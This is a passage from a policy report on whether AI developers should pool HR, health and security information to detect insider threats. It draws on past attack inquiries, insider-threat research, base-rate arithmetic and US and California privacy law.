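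According to AIN's *Germanwings Report Cites Self-Reporting Failure, German Law* (2016), the BEA partly blamed German regulations for lacking clear guidelines on when a threat to public safety outweighs medical confidentiality. It also cited weaknesses in the system for pilots to report their own illnesses, and Lubitz's probable fear that he would never fly professionally again if he told an aviation medical examiner. He therefore hid his illness from the examiners, who could ground him, while confiding in doctors who had to keep it confidential.

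Part of the airline group already knew about an earlier illness. Lubitz had interrupted his pilot training at Lufthansa, the parent company, for several months because of psychological problems, and returned in 2009 after his doctors cleared him. His aviation record then carried a code calling for special regular examinations. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Airlines need new rules on mental health, Germanwings inquiry says*, Lufthansa said after the crash that it had known about the depression, while Germanwings, which he joined in 2013, said it had not. If both statements are accurate, the two companies did not share the information even within one group. But Germanwings would have learned little about his state in 2015 from a depression from which he had apparently recovered six years before.

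### Should doctors have to report?

*BEA calls for controlled lifting of medical confidentiality* (Agence Europe, 2016) reports that the BEA called on the European Commission to write clear rules requiring healthcare providers to inform the authorities if they believe a patient threatens flight safety. Doctors would tell an authority only once the danger reached a stated level, the same kind of referral threshold that narrow teams use. The BEA did not propose opening pilots' medical records to airlines. An integrated threat team at Germanwings would have had no access to Lubitz's private doctors.

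According to The Regulatory Review's *What Should Regulators Do About Pilot Depression?* (2016), the agency paired this duty with mandatory medical follow-up for pilots with a history of mental illness and measures to soften the consequences for pilots who lose their licence through illness. Fortune (2016) gives the example of insurance that pays pilots who can no longer fly for medical reasons. The BEA ruled out in-depth psychological testing of all pilots as neither productive nor cost-effective.

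The main objection to a duty to report is that pilots would hide their illness from doctors as well. Lubitz's conduct supports this objection. He saw doctors when they were unlikely to tell anyone, and he kept quiet where honesty could have ended his career. If every doctor had been able to ground him, he might have seen none of them. The rule would then have produced no warning, and he would have gone without treatment.

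It is hard to estimate how many pilots would react this way. The Christian Science Monitor's *Should pilots have to go through tougher medical screenings?* reports that the BEA had trouble finding data on mental illness among pilots, partly because aviation workers are reluctant to report problems and partly because of confidentiality. This shows that pilots already conceal illness under the existing rules, but not how much more they would conceal under stricter ones.

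The BEA answers the objection by proposing softer consequences, which makes sense because pilots are less likely to hide a medical problem if they would lose less by reporting it. The American nuclear programme's temporary removals follow the same logic. But financial protection may not be enough, since Lufthansa said it already offered young pilots insurance against losing their licence on medical grounds, and Lubitz seems to have feared losing the work itself.

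There was also resistance on principle. Carrier Management (2016) quotes one response to the report that called medical confidentiality a fundamental good and asked for strict data protection standards in any list of illnesses that doctors must report. Such a list would be easier for doctors to apply than a threshold based on whether they believe a particular patient is dangerous, but it would cover many depressed pilots who pose no danger. The BEA itself said it did not want to stigmatise people with depression, according to AP (2016).

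### Passed on but not acted on: Fort Hood

Major Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed 13 people and wounded 32 at Fort Hood, a base in Texas, on 5 November 2009. US Senators Lieberman and Collins investigated what the government had known about him. In *A Ticking Time Bomb* (2011), they concluded that the Defense Department and the FBI together had enough information to detect that Hasan was turning to violent extremism, but failed to understand or act on it. His superiors had watched him change over several years, and the FBI had intercepted messages he sent to a suspected terrorist.

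A supervisor at Walter Reed, the military hospital in Washington where Hasan trained, twice tried to persuade him to leave the Army. In 2007 Hasan gave a lecture that was supposed to be about psychiatry but was almost entirely about the Koran. That August an instructor stopped another of his talks after two minutes because the class was protesting. Several people there thought Hasan was justifying suicide bombing. He also told classmates that his religion took precedence over the Constitution he had sworn to defend, and some of them reported him to superiors.

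The reports therefore reached people who could have disciplined him or sought his discharge, but they did neither. His programme directors ranked him in the bottom quarter of trainees, and he often missed work. Yet his formal evaluations praised his interest in Islam as valuable to national security, and the Army promoted him to major.

Hasan's superiors gave investigators various reasons, according to the Senate Homeland Security Committee. Some found a Muslim officer's unease about fighting other Muslims understandable. Others cited academic freedom, or said there were no standards for judging such a lecture. The Army was worried about losing a fellowship place, and Hasan was the only applicant. Some superiors thought a large base like Fort Hood would have enough other psychiatrists to monitor him. The officer who sent him there told a counterpart at the base, "you're getting our worst."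 One officer who had reported Hasan suspected that people feared a discrimination complaint. The senators were also concerned about this, although none of the superiors gave it as a reason.

Meanwhile, an FBI-led team in San Diego was investigating Anwar al-Aulaqi, a radical cleric in Yemen, and noticed that an American officer had written to him. The team was a Joint Terrorism Task Force, in which FBI agents work beside staff on loan from other agencies, including the Defense Department. One of its members looked Hasan up and misread "comm. officer", short for commissioned officer, as communications officer. On 7 January 2009 the team sent his messages to the task force in Washington, where Hasan was stationed, and asked for an inquiry.

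Washington took more than six weeks to assign the request to an investigator on loan from a Pentagon agency that deals with fraud and waste. He started work on the last day of a 90-day deadline and finished within four hours. After reading Hasan's glowing evaluations, he decided that Hasan had written to the cleric for legitimate research.

The investigator considered interviewing Hasan's superiors and colleagues. He decided against it because word might spread and expose the San Diego investigation, and because questions about Hasan could damage his career. FBI rules also required investigators to use the least intrusive means possible. Both concerns were reasonable, and critics of insider-threat programmes ask for this kind of protection from unfounded suspicion. But as a result, the one person checking on Hasan relied on a personnel file that his superiors had made misleading.

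The agent in San Diego thought the inquiry was "slim" and had a colleague complain, but he did not take the dispute to headquarters. Hasan kept writing to al-Aulaqi. The San Diego office assumed that Washington would look for later messages in an FBI database, but the investigator in Washington had no access to that database and did not know it existed. Nobody told the Army that one of its officers was writing to a suspected terrorist.

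### Which of these failures could an integrated team repair?

Most of the cases involve more than one kind of failure:

| Case | Not reported | Reported but not passed on | Passed on but not acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood | Evaluations left out Hasan's conduct | The FBI did not tell the Army about his messages | Superiors ignored complaints; the Washington task force closed its inquiry in four hours |
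| Navy Yard | Alexis hid arrests and debts from the Navy | His employer did not tell the government; his squadron did not tell the clearance office | Base police heard his delusions and left him at the hotel |
| Ivins | He did not disclose his illness | His medical record did not reach those who judged his fitness | Officials did not follow up on troubling behaviour |
| Germanwings | Lubitz hid his illness from aviation examiners | His doctors did not tell the airline or the authorities | None identified |
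| Teixeira | People in his unit held back details | None identified | People who knew of incidents failed to take proper action |

A team that had both the FBI's messages and the complaints from Walter Reed would probably have treated Hasan very differently. His case is the strongest example for combining reports, because the innocent explanation for the messages depended on a false account of his work, which his colleagues could have corrected in one conversation. Similarly, if the company had reported Alexis's delusions to the clearance office, officials there could have considered them alongside his arrests and debts.

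Both task forces that handled Hasan's case already included Defense Department staff, but the information still didn't reach the Army. The staff on loan did not all have access to the same databases, and the FBI and the Pentagon disagreed about whether those staff were supposed to carry information back. Lieberman and Collins worried that the task forces might be mere appendages of the FBI. An AI developer that invited HR and legal staff to a weekly meeting while security kept control of the files could repeat the mistake.

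Adding HR data would not have helped the Washington investigator much either. Hasan's evaluations supplied an innocent explanation for his messages, but it was wrong. The investigator would have found more praise in further evaluations, so he needed to speak to somebody who knew Hasan.

In the five cases here, the most serious failures to share information were between a contractor and the government, between the FBI and the Army, and between doctors and an airline. None of them clearly resulted from one company's HR and security departments each holding part of the evidence, which is the problem an AI developer's own integrated team would mainly address. That problem may still be common, as NPSA's study of insider cases suggests, but the five cases here are weaker evidence for it than they first appear.

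### Hindsight and the people nobody investigated

Each inquiry started with a disaster and worked backwards through one person's life. This makes scattered facts look like a pattern, because investigators already know the outcome and which facts to collect. Lieberman and Collins recognised that hindsight can hide the ambiguity officials faced and their competing priorities, so they tried to judge decisions on the information that officials had readily available and considered.

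This precaution makes the judgement of individual officials fairer, but it doesn't correct for selection. The Senate investigators examined Hasan because he had killed people. They did not examine every officer who gave an offensive lecture, failed to turn up for work and later retired without harming anyone, so nobody can work out from this case how often such behaviour comes before violence. The other cases have the same gap. Many pilots have recovered from depression and flown safely, and many sailors have got into trouble at nightclubs without going on to kill anyone.

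Some of the evidence is less vulnerable to hindsight. On 6 August, almost six weeks before Alexis's attack, the hotel clerk at Newport wrote down the travel coordinator's fear that he could harm others. The coordinator later denied having said this, but the note is still stronger evidence than anything a witness remembered afterwards. The description of Hasan as a "ticking time bomb" comes from investigators' interviews after the shooting. The officers may well have thought so at the time, but the shooting gave them strong reason to remember their doubts as stronger and clearer than they had been.

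The Navy concluded that Alexis would have lost his access if his employers had reported him and if officials had then judged the case properly and acted on it. Officials might still have failed to do so. The Navy's clearance office had already reviewed his arrest and debts and approved him, and the base police had seen the microphone on the ceiling and left. A report in August would have greatly improved the odds of preventing the shooting, but it would not have guaranteed it.

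Ivins's case is the least certain of all. According to KUNC (2011), the panel said that the attacks "could have been anticipated" and prevented, and that his psychiatric history was considerable circumstantial evidence of his guilt. But a separate independent review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove he was the attacker. Using the same records to help show both that he did it and that his employer should have seen it coming risks circular reasoning. If Ivins was innocent, his file is an example of a false positive.

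The Hospitalist also criticises the panel, noting that ethical guidelines caution psychologists against combining clinical and investigative roles because doing so risks unintended bias, and that Ivins's distasteful traits could persuade readers of his guilt. The panel did not claim that such traits identify attackers, and according to Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), none of its members believed that a bioterrorist profile exists. An employer that searched its staff for people resembling Ivins would therefore go further than the panel did, and would mostly find unhappy employees who had never hurt anyone.

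## Does joining reports up find more real threats?

Most research on insiders has the same weakness as those five inquiries, because it starts with people who have already done harm. It offers many case histories and a plausible theory of why scattered signs belong together, but very little data on how often those signs lead to harm.

### The critical path

The leading theory is the critical path. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), describe four steps by which a troubled employee can become a dangerous one:

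1. The person brings a predisposition to the job, such as a psychiatric condition, a drinking problem, poor social skills, a history of breaking rules, or ties to people with hostile interests.
2. Stress builds up at home, at work or over money.
3. The person starts to behave in ways that worry others, for example by quarrelling, breaking security rules or hiding foreign travel.
4. The organisation responds badly. Managers may ignore the behaviour, investigate it poorly, or dismiss the person so abruptly that they create a new grievance.

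Shaw and Sellers say that risk grows as these factors accumulate, although good management can still take someone off the path. The clearest reason for pooling reports is that different departments tend to see different steps, as in the engineer's case, so no single department can tell that the factors are accumulating.

An integrated threat team that spots a cluster of signs and confronts the employee clumsily could provoke the harm it wants to prevent. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for monitoring executives' communications and hacked the company several years later. He said he did it because security staff had treated him in a rude and humiliating way.

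The evidence that the early steps predict anything is weak. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 of whom had difficulties with alcohol, but they give no figure for similar officials who did not spy. They base their claim that the steps come in roughly this order on an unpublished preliminary analysis, and they list the order as a hypothesis that researchers could still test. They accept that only a small minority of people with these predispositions ever act, and that the ability to predict who will is "not well established".

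Practitioners have adopted the theory anyway. It has featured often in discussions of insider risk since 2015, according to CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. Shaw and Sellers suggested that analysts could assign points to each factor and add them up to get a risk score.

The US Defense Department considered screening all its applicants for the predispositions in the first step of the critical path. Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, reviewed the published research for the department and interviewed nine experts. They found solid evidence linking predispositions to insider attacks, but much of it came from individual cases that researchers assessed after the event. The report's preface describes the critical path as "a descriptive framework rather than a predictive model". They advised against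 screening everyone and recommended starting with the riskiest jobs.

### What the case collections can show

Many of the figures on warning signs come from the US Secret Service and CERT, a cybersecurity programme at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Insider Threat Study*, Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005) examined 49 incidents of computer sabotage in American critical infrastructure between 1996 and 2002. They found the cases through news reports, court databases and Secret Service files. They traced each one back from the damage to when the insider first had the idea, and used records and interviews to answer several hundred questions about it.

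In 92 percent of cases, a specific event or series of events triggered the insider's sabotage, most often the loss of a job. About 80 percent of the saboteurs had already behaved in ways that worried someone, including lateness, arguments and poor work. In 31 percent of cases, other people, usually colleagues, knew something about the insider's plans or activities.

The study shows how many saboteurs had behaved badly, but it had no comparison group, so an employer can't use it to work out how likely a badly behaved employee is to become a saboteur. If 40 percent of ordinary staff were also late, argumentative or unproductive at some point over the same period, such behaviour would be only twice as common among saboteurs, and about 2,000 people in a company of 5,000 would have shown it. Keeney and colleagues also caution that their cases may not be representative, because employers are often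 reluctant to reveal sabotage.

Even so, some of the figures are useful for deciding what to share. Only 31 percent of the saboteurs had a disciplinary record, while 80 percent had behaved in ways that worried someone. A hub that collected only HR's disciplinary files would have missed most of the saboteurs. Colleagues' concerns would have reached it only if someone had reported them.

Employers could have prevented some of the sabotage without predicting anyone's behaviour. By the time of the attack, 59 percent of the insiders had left the organisation, and in 26 percent of cases they could still attack because their employer had not disabled their access. HR could close that gap just by telling security who is leaving and when. This is the study's best evidence for linking the two departments, but it supports sharing departure dates rather than suspicions about staff. Sharing those dates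 would not have prevented every attack, because another 31 percent attacked after their employer had cut off their access.

In the 2005 study, people who had been dismissed or laid off carried out about a third of sabotage incidents. Later writers have sometimes made dismissal look more dangerous than that. Shaw and Sellers, for example, say that dismissed employees carried out more than 80 percent of sabotage incidents.

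CERT's collection has since grown much larger. Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) drew on 150 insider cyber crimes and modelled 54 cases of sabotage in detail. By 2021, when Gardner, Horneman and colleagues published *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, CERT had more than 3,000 incidents. In every one, a court had convicted the insider or found them liable, so the collection still contains no innocent people to compare them with. More cases of this kind improve the description of insiders but don't show how to tell them from their colleagues.

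Better data would have to come from employers, who rarely release it. De Valk (2019), in *On Screening and the Insider Threat*, says that HR departments dislike disclosing cases and that their files are incomplete, which makes it hardly possible to build a theory. A proper test would mean recording warning signs for a whole workforce and then waiting to see who did harm. Serious insider attacks are so rare that this would take a huge workforce or many years. Baweja and colleagues suggest studying lesser misconduct at work instead, because it happens more often.

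### Tests on simulated workplaces

Because real data is scarce, researchers have recently generated records for an imaginary company, planted some threats in them and tested whether software can find the threats.

The best result for combining evidence comes from *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026). False alarms fell from about 80 a day to about six when its software raised an alert only if different kinds of evidence supported each other. CERT simulated the test data, although the paper describes it as real. A low number of false alarms also means little by itself, because another method in the same comparison raised fewer than one a day and detected almost nobody.

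*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) used Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025, to search 385 log entries. The model found all four planted threats but also raised 39 false alarms, so fewer than one in ten alerts was correct. About one entry in 100 was a threat, which is probably a far higher share than in a real company's logs.

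In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), two AI models scored the same on the accuracy of their final verdicts, but one had escalated three people for review and the other 41. A company that bought the second system because of its score could end up investigating a large part of its staff.

*HBEE* (2026) simulated staff who grow suspicious of one another, which is closer to the reports that colleagues make. Its results imply that if a malicious insider adapts, a system that flags the people colleagues most suspect may disproportionately flag innocent ones. The paper therefore recommends using such flags only to decide whom a human should look into first, and never to penalize anyone automatically.

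These tests are useful for comparing methods. Newer AI models would probably do better than the ones tested, but no model can learn from an invented workforce how often real employees with these signs go on to cause harm.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows what pooling reports could achieve and what that depends on. Suppose an AI developer has 5,000 staff, five of whom intend harm. HR checks for one warning sign, such as serious conflict at work, and security checks for another, such as unusual downloads. Each check flags 60 percent of the people who intend harm and 5 percent of everyone else. These figures are assumptions because nobody has measured the real ones.

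| Rule for flagging someone | People flagged | Of whom intend harm | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign alone | 253 | 3 | 1.2% |
| Either sign | 491 | 4.2 | 0.9% |
| Both signs, if their errors are independent | 14 | 1.8 | 12.6% |
| Both signs, if 30% of their errors coincide | 77 | 1.8 | 2.3% |

On average, one sign alone catches three of the five but also flags about 250 of the 4,995 innocent staff. If the signs work independently, requiring both catches 36 percent of the five (60 percent of 60 percent), or an average of 1.8 people. It wrongly flags only 0.25 percent of the innocent staff, or about 12 people.

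HR and security already have all 491 names between them, but without pooling their lists, neither knows which 14 people are on both. Pooling adds no new insiders to the lists, but it lets the company investigate those 14 people first, which matters because a proper investigation takes time. If the company could investigate only 14 people, it would find 1.8 insiders on average by choosing those on both lists, compared with 0.17 by choosing at random from security's list.

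That is roughly a tenfold improvement, but someone who investigates only the overlap will miss 3.2 of the five insiders. About 12 of the 14 people in the overlap are innocent, so two signs may justify a conversation with a manager but hardly a suspension. Many of the people such lists identify need HR's support with alcohol, drugs, stress or mental health rather than attention from security, according to a keynote address by Lang (2018), who directed the Defense Department's personnel security research centre.

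The improvement also depends heavily on the errors being independent, which they often won't be. The engineer's failing marriage could explain both her quarrels at work and her download at two in the morning. HBEE's warning about false positives lists medical problems, family circumstances, changes of role and neurodivergence, any of which could produce several signs at once. If 30 percent of the innocent people flagged by one sign are also flagged by the other, the overlap grows from 14 people to 77, and only 2.3 percent of them intend harm. A third or fourth sign with the same cause would add very little. An integrated team therefore needs to check whether reports from different departments are separate evidence or effects of the same problem.

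Pooling reports can also clear people. If HR or a manager could rule out four-fifths of security's 250 false alarms without clearing anyone who intends harm, about 53 people would remain. Of those, 5.7 percent would be real threats, more than twice the share in the overlapping case. Employers seem to make little use of this. MITRE's *Accounting for Protective Factors in Screening, Vetting, and Insider Threat Decision-Making* notes that employers use favourable information about staff only to offset unfavourable information, and proposes using it to sort cases too. But favourable information can be wrong, as Hasan's glowing evaluations were.

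### Will colleagues report what they see?

The arithmetic assumes that people will make reports. HR can only know about a conflict or a drinking problem if somebody mentions it, and people are reluctant to do that even when the rules require it.

*Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (Wood and Marshall-Mies, 2003) is a study of US government staff with security clearances. The researchers interviewed 45 managers at 20 agencies and held six focus groups with 20 supervisors and 19 other employees. The rules required these employees to report a wide range of concerns about colleagues, including drinking, debt and emotional problems. Nearly all participants agreed that hardly any reports came in.

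Earlier figures in the same study support this. In 864 cases where the Defense Department revoked a clearance, co-workers supplied at most about 1 percent of the relevant information. Even when investigators interviewed co-workers during routine clearance reviews, they learned something relevant in only 1 to 3 percent of cases, depending on the agency. Interviews with former spouses produced relevant information in 16 to 29 percent of cases.

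Supervisors in the focus groups said they would report an obvious threat to security without hesitation. They were much less willing to report personal problems, because they couldn't see what a colleague's drinking or divorce had to do with espionage and didn't want to end anyone's career. The first two steps of the critical path depend on information about these personal problems. Pooling reports may therefore yield plenty of information about breaches that security would have found anyway, but little about the problems that came before them.

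A 1992 survey of 13,432 federal employees, which Wood and Marshall-Mies also describe, shows the same pattern for other wrongdoing. Only 23 employees had seen someone take a bribe or kickback, and 78 percent of them reported it. Of the 281 who had seen someone use an official position for personal benefit, 35 percent reported it. Two-fifths of the employees who reported illegal or wasteful activity said they had suffered retaliation or been threatened with it.

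People's choice of where to report a concern also depends on what they expect to happen next. Many supervisors preferred HR to security because HR could choose from a range of penalties, while security could only keep or remove a clearance. "With Security, it's the death penalty!" one joked. Another had reluctantly told an investigator that a colleague should not hold a clearance. The investigators dismissed her report, the colleague soon had a breakdown, and the supervisor said she would think two or three times before speaking up again.

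Supervisors who go to HR because it is not security may stop once they learn that HR passes everything on. Wood and Marshall-Mies did not test this, and some of their evidence favours closer links. Managers at several agencies complained that security and the counselling service competed or failed to communicate, and that nobody knew whether employees who asked for help would be punished. Clear rules on what each department shares might encourage more people to come forward. Wood and Marshall-Mies also reviewed research which found that employees who trust management are more likely to report, because they expect protection and believe someone will act.

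The study recommended requiring reports only of serious behaviour with an obvious link to security, and sending people with personal problems to counselling or other help. It also recommended that security managers protect the identity of anyone who reports and, where appropriate, tell them what came of the report. According to *Personnel Security*, a guide from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Defense Department's researchers then drew up a short list of behaviours that staff should report.

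Experts interviewed for a 2019 study by PERSEREC, the Defense Department's research centre, again asked for clearer policy, training with realistic scenarios and better relations between supervisors and security managers. MITRE's *Supervisors as a Security Sensor* says that security teams still struggle to use what supervisors know. The department's human resources agency (DHRA, 2022) produced a workshop to build trust between HR and insider-threat hubs. One exercise concerns a difficult aircraft maintainer whom everyone tolerates because he is good at his job. CISA advises employers to treat reports with discretion and to stress that the aim is to help co-workers. The advice is sensible, but none of these sources measures whether following it produces more reports.

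People are reluctant to report, and organisations also fail to pass on what they have already written down. *Personnel Security Underreporting* (Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2019) checked serious events from five Defense Department data sources, including sexual assaults, criminal investigations, arrests and failed drug tests, against the department's security records. Between 65 and 99 percent had no matching report, depending on the kind of event and how long the study allowed for one to appear. For failed drug tests, the figure was 91 to 98 percent.

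The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because a report filed late or under an unexpected heading would not have counted as a match. But it is still very large, and an official record of a failed drug test doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to inform on a friend. Dickerhoof and colleagues recommend sending such records to the security system automatically. Their study is good evidence that information gets lost between departments, but it doesn't show how many threats the missing records would have revealed.

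### Support as prevention

An employer can also reduce the number of people who want to do harm. In the sabotage study, 85 percent of the insiders had a grievance beforehand, nearly always about work, and revenge was at least part of the motive in 84 percent of cases. Managers who settle grievances early, or handle a dismissal decently, might prevent some attacks, though they wouldn't know which ones.

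CERT began studying this idea, which it calls positive deterrence, in 2016. Its researchers compared how often insider incidents occurred with how far staff felt supported by their organisation, engaged in their jobs and connected to colleagues. Gardner and colleagues report that misbehaviour was lower where people felt more supported. They recommend incentives that align the interests of staff and employer, alongside the usual monitoring and access controls.

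This is only a correlation. Support may prevent misbehaviour, or managers may withdraw support from people who misbehave. Good management would also do little to stop a spy who took the job to steal. But it has a great advantage over warning signs, because nobody has to identify the five dangerous people among 5,000. It also benefits the other 4,995, any of whom could be harmed by a false alarm.

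Supportive managers may also hear more. Jeffrey Carney, convicted of espionage, said in a prison interview that it would have stopped him, at least for a while, if someone had told his supervisor he had a problem. Carney has reason to shift some of the blame, but his account fits the fourth step of the critical path.

### How lost trust can cancel the gain

The worked example can show how much a loss of trust would matter. Suppose staff discover that HR now shares their remarks with security, and half the useful reports about people who intend harm stop. HR's sign then catches 30 percent of those people instead of 60 percent. Suppose also that mistaken and malicious reports continue at the old rate, perhaps because the people who make them care less about the consequences for a colleague.

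If 30 percent of the errors coincide, the two signs together now flag about 76 people, of whom 0.9 intend harm. That is 1.2 percent, the same as security's sign achieved alone, so the company has damaged its staff's trust without getting a more accurate list. If the errors were independent, pooling would still improve accuracy, with 6.7 percent of the flags correct, but it would find half as many insiders as before the loss of trust. If mistaken reports fell as much as useful ones, the list would stay about as accurate as it was before the loss of trust, but it would also find only half as many insiders.

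How staff at a real AI developer would react to reports being joined up is unknown. The risk of losing information is smallest for facts that HR receives whether or not anyone volunteers them, such as departure dates, disciplinary findings and failed drug tests. It is greatest for what a worried friend confides, which is also the hardest information to get any other way.

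## What may an employer lawfully pass between HR, health and security staff?

An employer can usually tell its security team when someone is leaving or what a disciplinary inquiry found. A friend's worry about a colleague's drinking is harder to share lawfully, because it may be health information. The law protects health information in all the main places where frontier AI developers employ people: California, where most of them are based, and the UK and the EU, where several also have staff.

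In the United States, no general rule stops HR from telling security about an employee, but statutes on particular subjects, such as disability and background checks, set limits. In the EU and the UK, by contrast, an employer needs a lawful reason each time it uses personal information, including when HR passes a file to security.

### Medical files in the United States

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) covers employers with 15 or more employees. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), a federal agency, enforces its rules on employment. Under EEOC's *Medical examinations and inquiries specifically permitted* (2024), employers must keep the results of medical examinations and questions on separate forms, in separate confidential files. Only three groups may learn some of what those files contain:

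- Supervisors and managers may learn of necessary restrictions on the employee's work and of accommodations, which are adjustments such as later hours.
- First aid and safety staff may learn of a disability that might require emergency treatment.
- Government officials who are checking compliance may obtain relevant information on request.

Insider-threat analysts are not on this list. An employer may tell a guard trained in first aid that an employee has epilepsy, but no exception lets it tell an analyst about an engineer's depression so that the analyst can assess whether she is easier for an outsider to recruit.

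CISA recommends that integrated threat teams share information on a need-to-know basis. But need-to-know sharing is not strict enough for medical records, according to an EEOC lawyer quoted in Workforce's *How Strict Is the ADA's Requirement That Medical Information Be Kept Separate*. An employer had asked whether a suspension record could mention further medical information, available to those who needed it. The lawyer thought this would break the ADA's rule.

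Courts have sometimes been more flexible. Equip for Equality's *Confidentiality Requirements under the ADA* (2018) describes a case in which a factory's health manager told a supervisor that an employee had alcoholic pancreatitis, fearing that the employee might arrive impaired and work near heavy machinery. The court accepted the disclosure as notice of a work restriction, although nobody had restricted the employee's work. An AI developer would find it harder to make that argument about an employee with a desk job.

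The EEOC and many courts also disagree about information that employees volunteer. The EEOC considers it confidential, while Equip for Equality finds that courts generally protect only what the employer asked for. In one case, a man who trained truck drivers told HR that he had HIV, and the company had his prospective trainees sign a consent form about it. He lost his confidentiality claim because he had volunteered the diagnosis. In another, an employer emailed an absent worker to ask what was going on, and he replied that he had a migraine. The court did not protect his answer, because the employer had no prior reason to think he was ill.

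A developer could rely on these rulings to send volunteered diagnoses to security, but staff would soon learn not to volunteer them. Equip for Equality already advises employees who want privacy not to disclose medical information until the employer specifically asks for it.

The restrictions also apply when security staff question other people about an employee. According to the EEOC's *Questions and Answers*, asking a co-worker, relative or doctor about an employee's disability is a medical inquiry, though an employer may always ask how someone is. Employers may make a medical inquiry only if they reasonably believe, based on objective evidence, that a health condition will impair the employee's essential work or make the employee dangerous. In a staff letter, the EEOC (2018) explains that employers usually meet this standard when they know of a condition, have seen performance problems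 and can reasonably connect the two. Even then, they may obtain only the information they need to decide. An investigator could therefore ask the engineer's friend about the foreign start-up, but would need such evidence before asking whether the engineer was being treated for alcoholism.

Investigators sometimes find medical information by accident. In a case that Equip for Equality describes, a federal inspector general's office came across an accommodation request while lawfully searching an employee's emails, and the court found no violation. That ruling would not protect a company that searched emails to find out who was ill.

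### When is a health condition a "direct threat"?

An employer that wants to exclude someone because of a danger linked to a disability must show a direct threat. EEOC's *Regulations to Implement the Equal Employment Provisions* define this as "a significant risk of substantial harm to the health or safety" of the employee or others that reasonable accommodation cannot eliminate or reduce. The employer must assess the individual's present ability to do the job safely, using sound medical judgement or the best objective evidence. It must consider how long the risk will last and how severe, likely and imminent the harm is.

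The EEOC's *Appendix to 29 CFR Part 1630* requires a high probability of substantial harm, not just a slightly raised risk. If the condition is mental or emotional, the employer must identify the specific behaviour that creates the threat. For example, a law firm could not reject someone with a history of mental illness because the stress of trying to make partner might cause a relapse. Any list of warning signs would fall far short of this standard. In the worked example above, most people with two warning signs were innocent, even on generous assumptions.

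The test also concerns health and safety, so it fits the theft of model weights poorly. The possibility that stolen weights would eventually help someone hurt people looks too speculative to justify excluding an engineer because she is depressed.

Temporary measures carry legal risk too. The EEOC rules can protect someone put on involuntary leave because of a perceived impairment, even if they are not ill. The nuclear weapons programme can remove workers as a precaution because a federal regulation requires it to, and employers have a defence when another federal law requires their action. The same defence may help a developer that must report on staff with security clearances, who have also consented to much more scrutiny, but it would not cover the rest of the workforce.

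Employers can often avoid the medical question by acting on conduct. The EEOC accepts that an employer may discipline someone for theft, sabotage or threats even if a disability caused the behaviour, provided it would treat other employees the same way. But the rule broken must matter to the job. In one EEOC example, a warehouse worker with a psychiatric disability becomes dishevelled and curt while his work stays good. He has no customer contact and little contact with colleagues, so disciplining him under the company's dress and courtesy rules would violate the ADA. Some insider-threat programmes would record the same changes as warning signs.

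### Counsellors, health plans and outside investigators

HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, applies to health plans, most healthcare providers and the companies that process data for them. It excludes employment records, so it does not cover a sick note in HR's files, though people often assume it does. J. J. Keller's *With employee medical records safeguards and confidentiality are key* calls the ADA, not HIPAA, the most significant medical privacy law for employers.

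HIPAA protects claims data in the company's health plan, and the employer may not use that data for employment decisions. HIPAA may also cover a counselling service that provides treatment. California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act requires employers themselves to protect medical information they receive and, with some exceptions, to get written authorisation before using or disclosing it.

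Counsellors can break confidentiality to prevent violence. HIPAA lets a provider warn someone who can prevent a serious and imminent threat. In California, a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens physical violence against an identifiable victim has a duty to protect that person, and can meet it by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. A patient's debts or resentment of an employer would not meet this legal threshold for referral.

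The Fair Credit Reporting Act matters when a company hires outside investigators because it covers reports on a person's character and reputation as well as their credit. An employer must normally get the employee's written permission before buying such a report and give them a copy before acting on it. These steps would warn an employee suspected of theft. In 2003 Congress exempted investigations of suspected misconduct at work and of compliance with laws or the employer's existing written policies. The investigator may report only to the employer, its agents and certain authorities. If the employer then punishes the employee, it must provide a summary of the findings but need not name the sources.

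The exemption does not cover credit investigations. An outside firm could secretly look into the engineer's download, but the company would need her permission to buy a credit report showing whether she was in debt. Without it, the company would lack information that a government hub would expect to see.

### Privacy rights in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered employees of larger companies since January 2023. They can ask what information their employer holds about them, get a copy, correct it and sometimes have it deleted. The employer must tell them why it collects the information and may use it only as reasonably necessary and proportionate for that purpose or a compatible one. Within those limits, HR can share information with security, but a developer that plans to do so routinely should say so in its privacy notice.

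The engineer could use these rights to ask for her threat file, including conclusions the team had drawn about her. The company could withhold privileged legal advice. It could also withhold details if disclosing them would infringe other people's rights, which gives it grounds to protect the colleague who reported her. She could also invoke the state constitution's right to privacy, which binds private employers. Courts weigh how serious the intrusion is against the employer's reasons for it.

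From 1 July 2027, California's SB 947 will restrict automated threat scoring. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone, according to K&L Gates' *California Employment Law Update For 2027* (2026). If they rely primarily on one, a person must review and corroborate the decision, and the employee must receive written notice. The law also forbids using such systems to infer an employee's protected status. Disability is a protected status in California, so using software to infer depression from late logins would probably be unlawful.

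### California's workplace-violence law

Threats are the clearest case in which Californian law pushes departments to share information. *Senate Bill No. 553* (California Legislature, 2023) has required most employers in the state to have a written plan for preventing workplace violence since July 2024. They must accept, respond to and investigate reports, tell employees the results, and prohibit retaliation against people who report.

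Under the law, a threat can be a text, an online post or physical conduct. It must convey an intent to cause physical harm or fear of physical harm, or be reasonably perceived to do so, and it must serve no legitimate purpose. The law covers violence by present and former employees as well as strangers. The plan must name the people responsible and describe their roles, but the law does not require an integrated threat team. A company where HR did not pass on a threat because it had no way to report it to security would struggle to show that its plan was effective.

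The law also limits what each record may contain:

| Record | What the employer must leave out | Who can demand to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Violent incident log | Anything that identifies a person involved | The state regulator; employees and their representatives, within 15 days |
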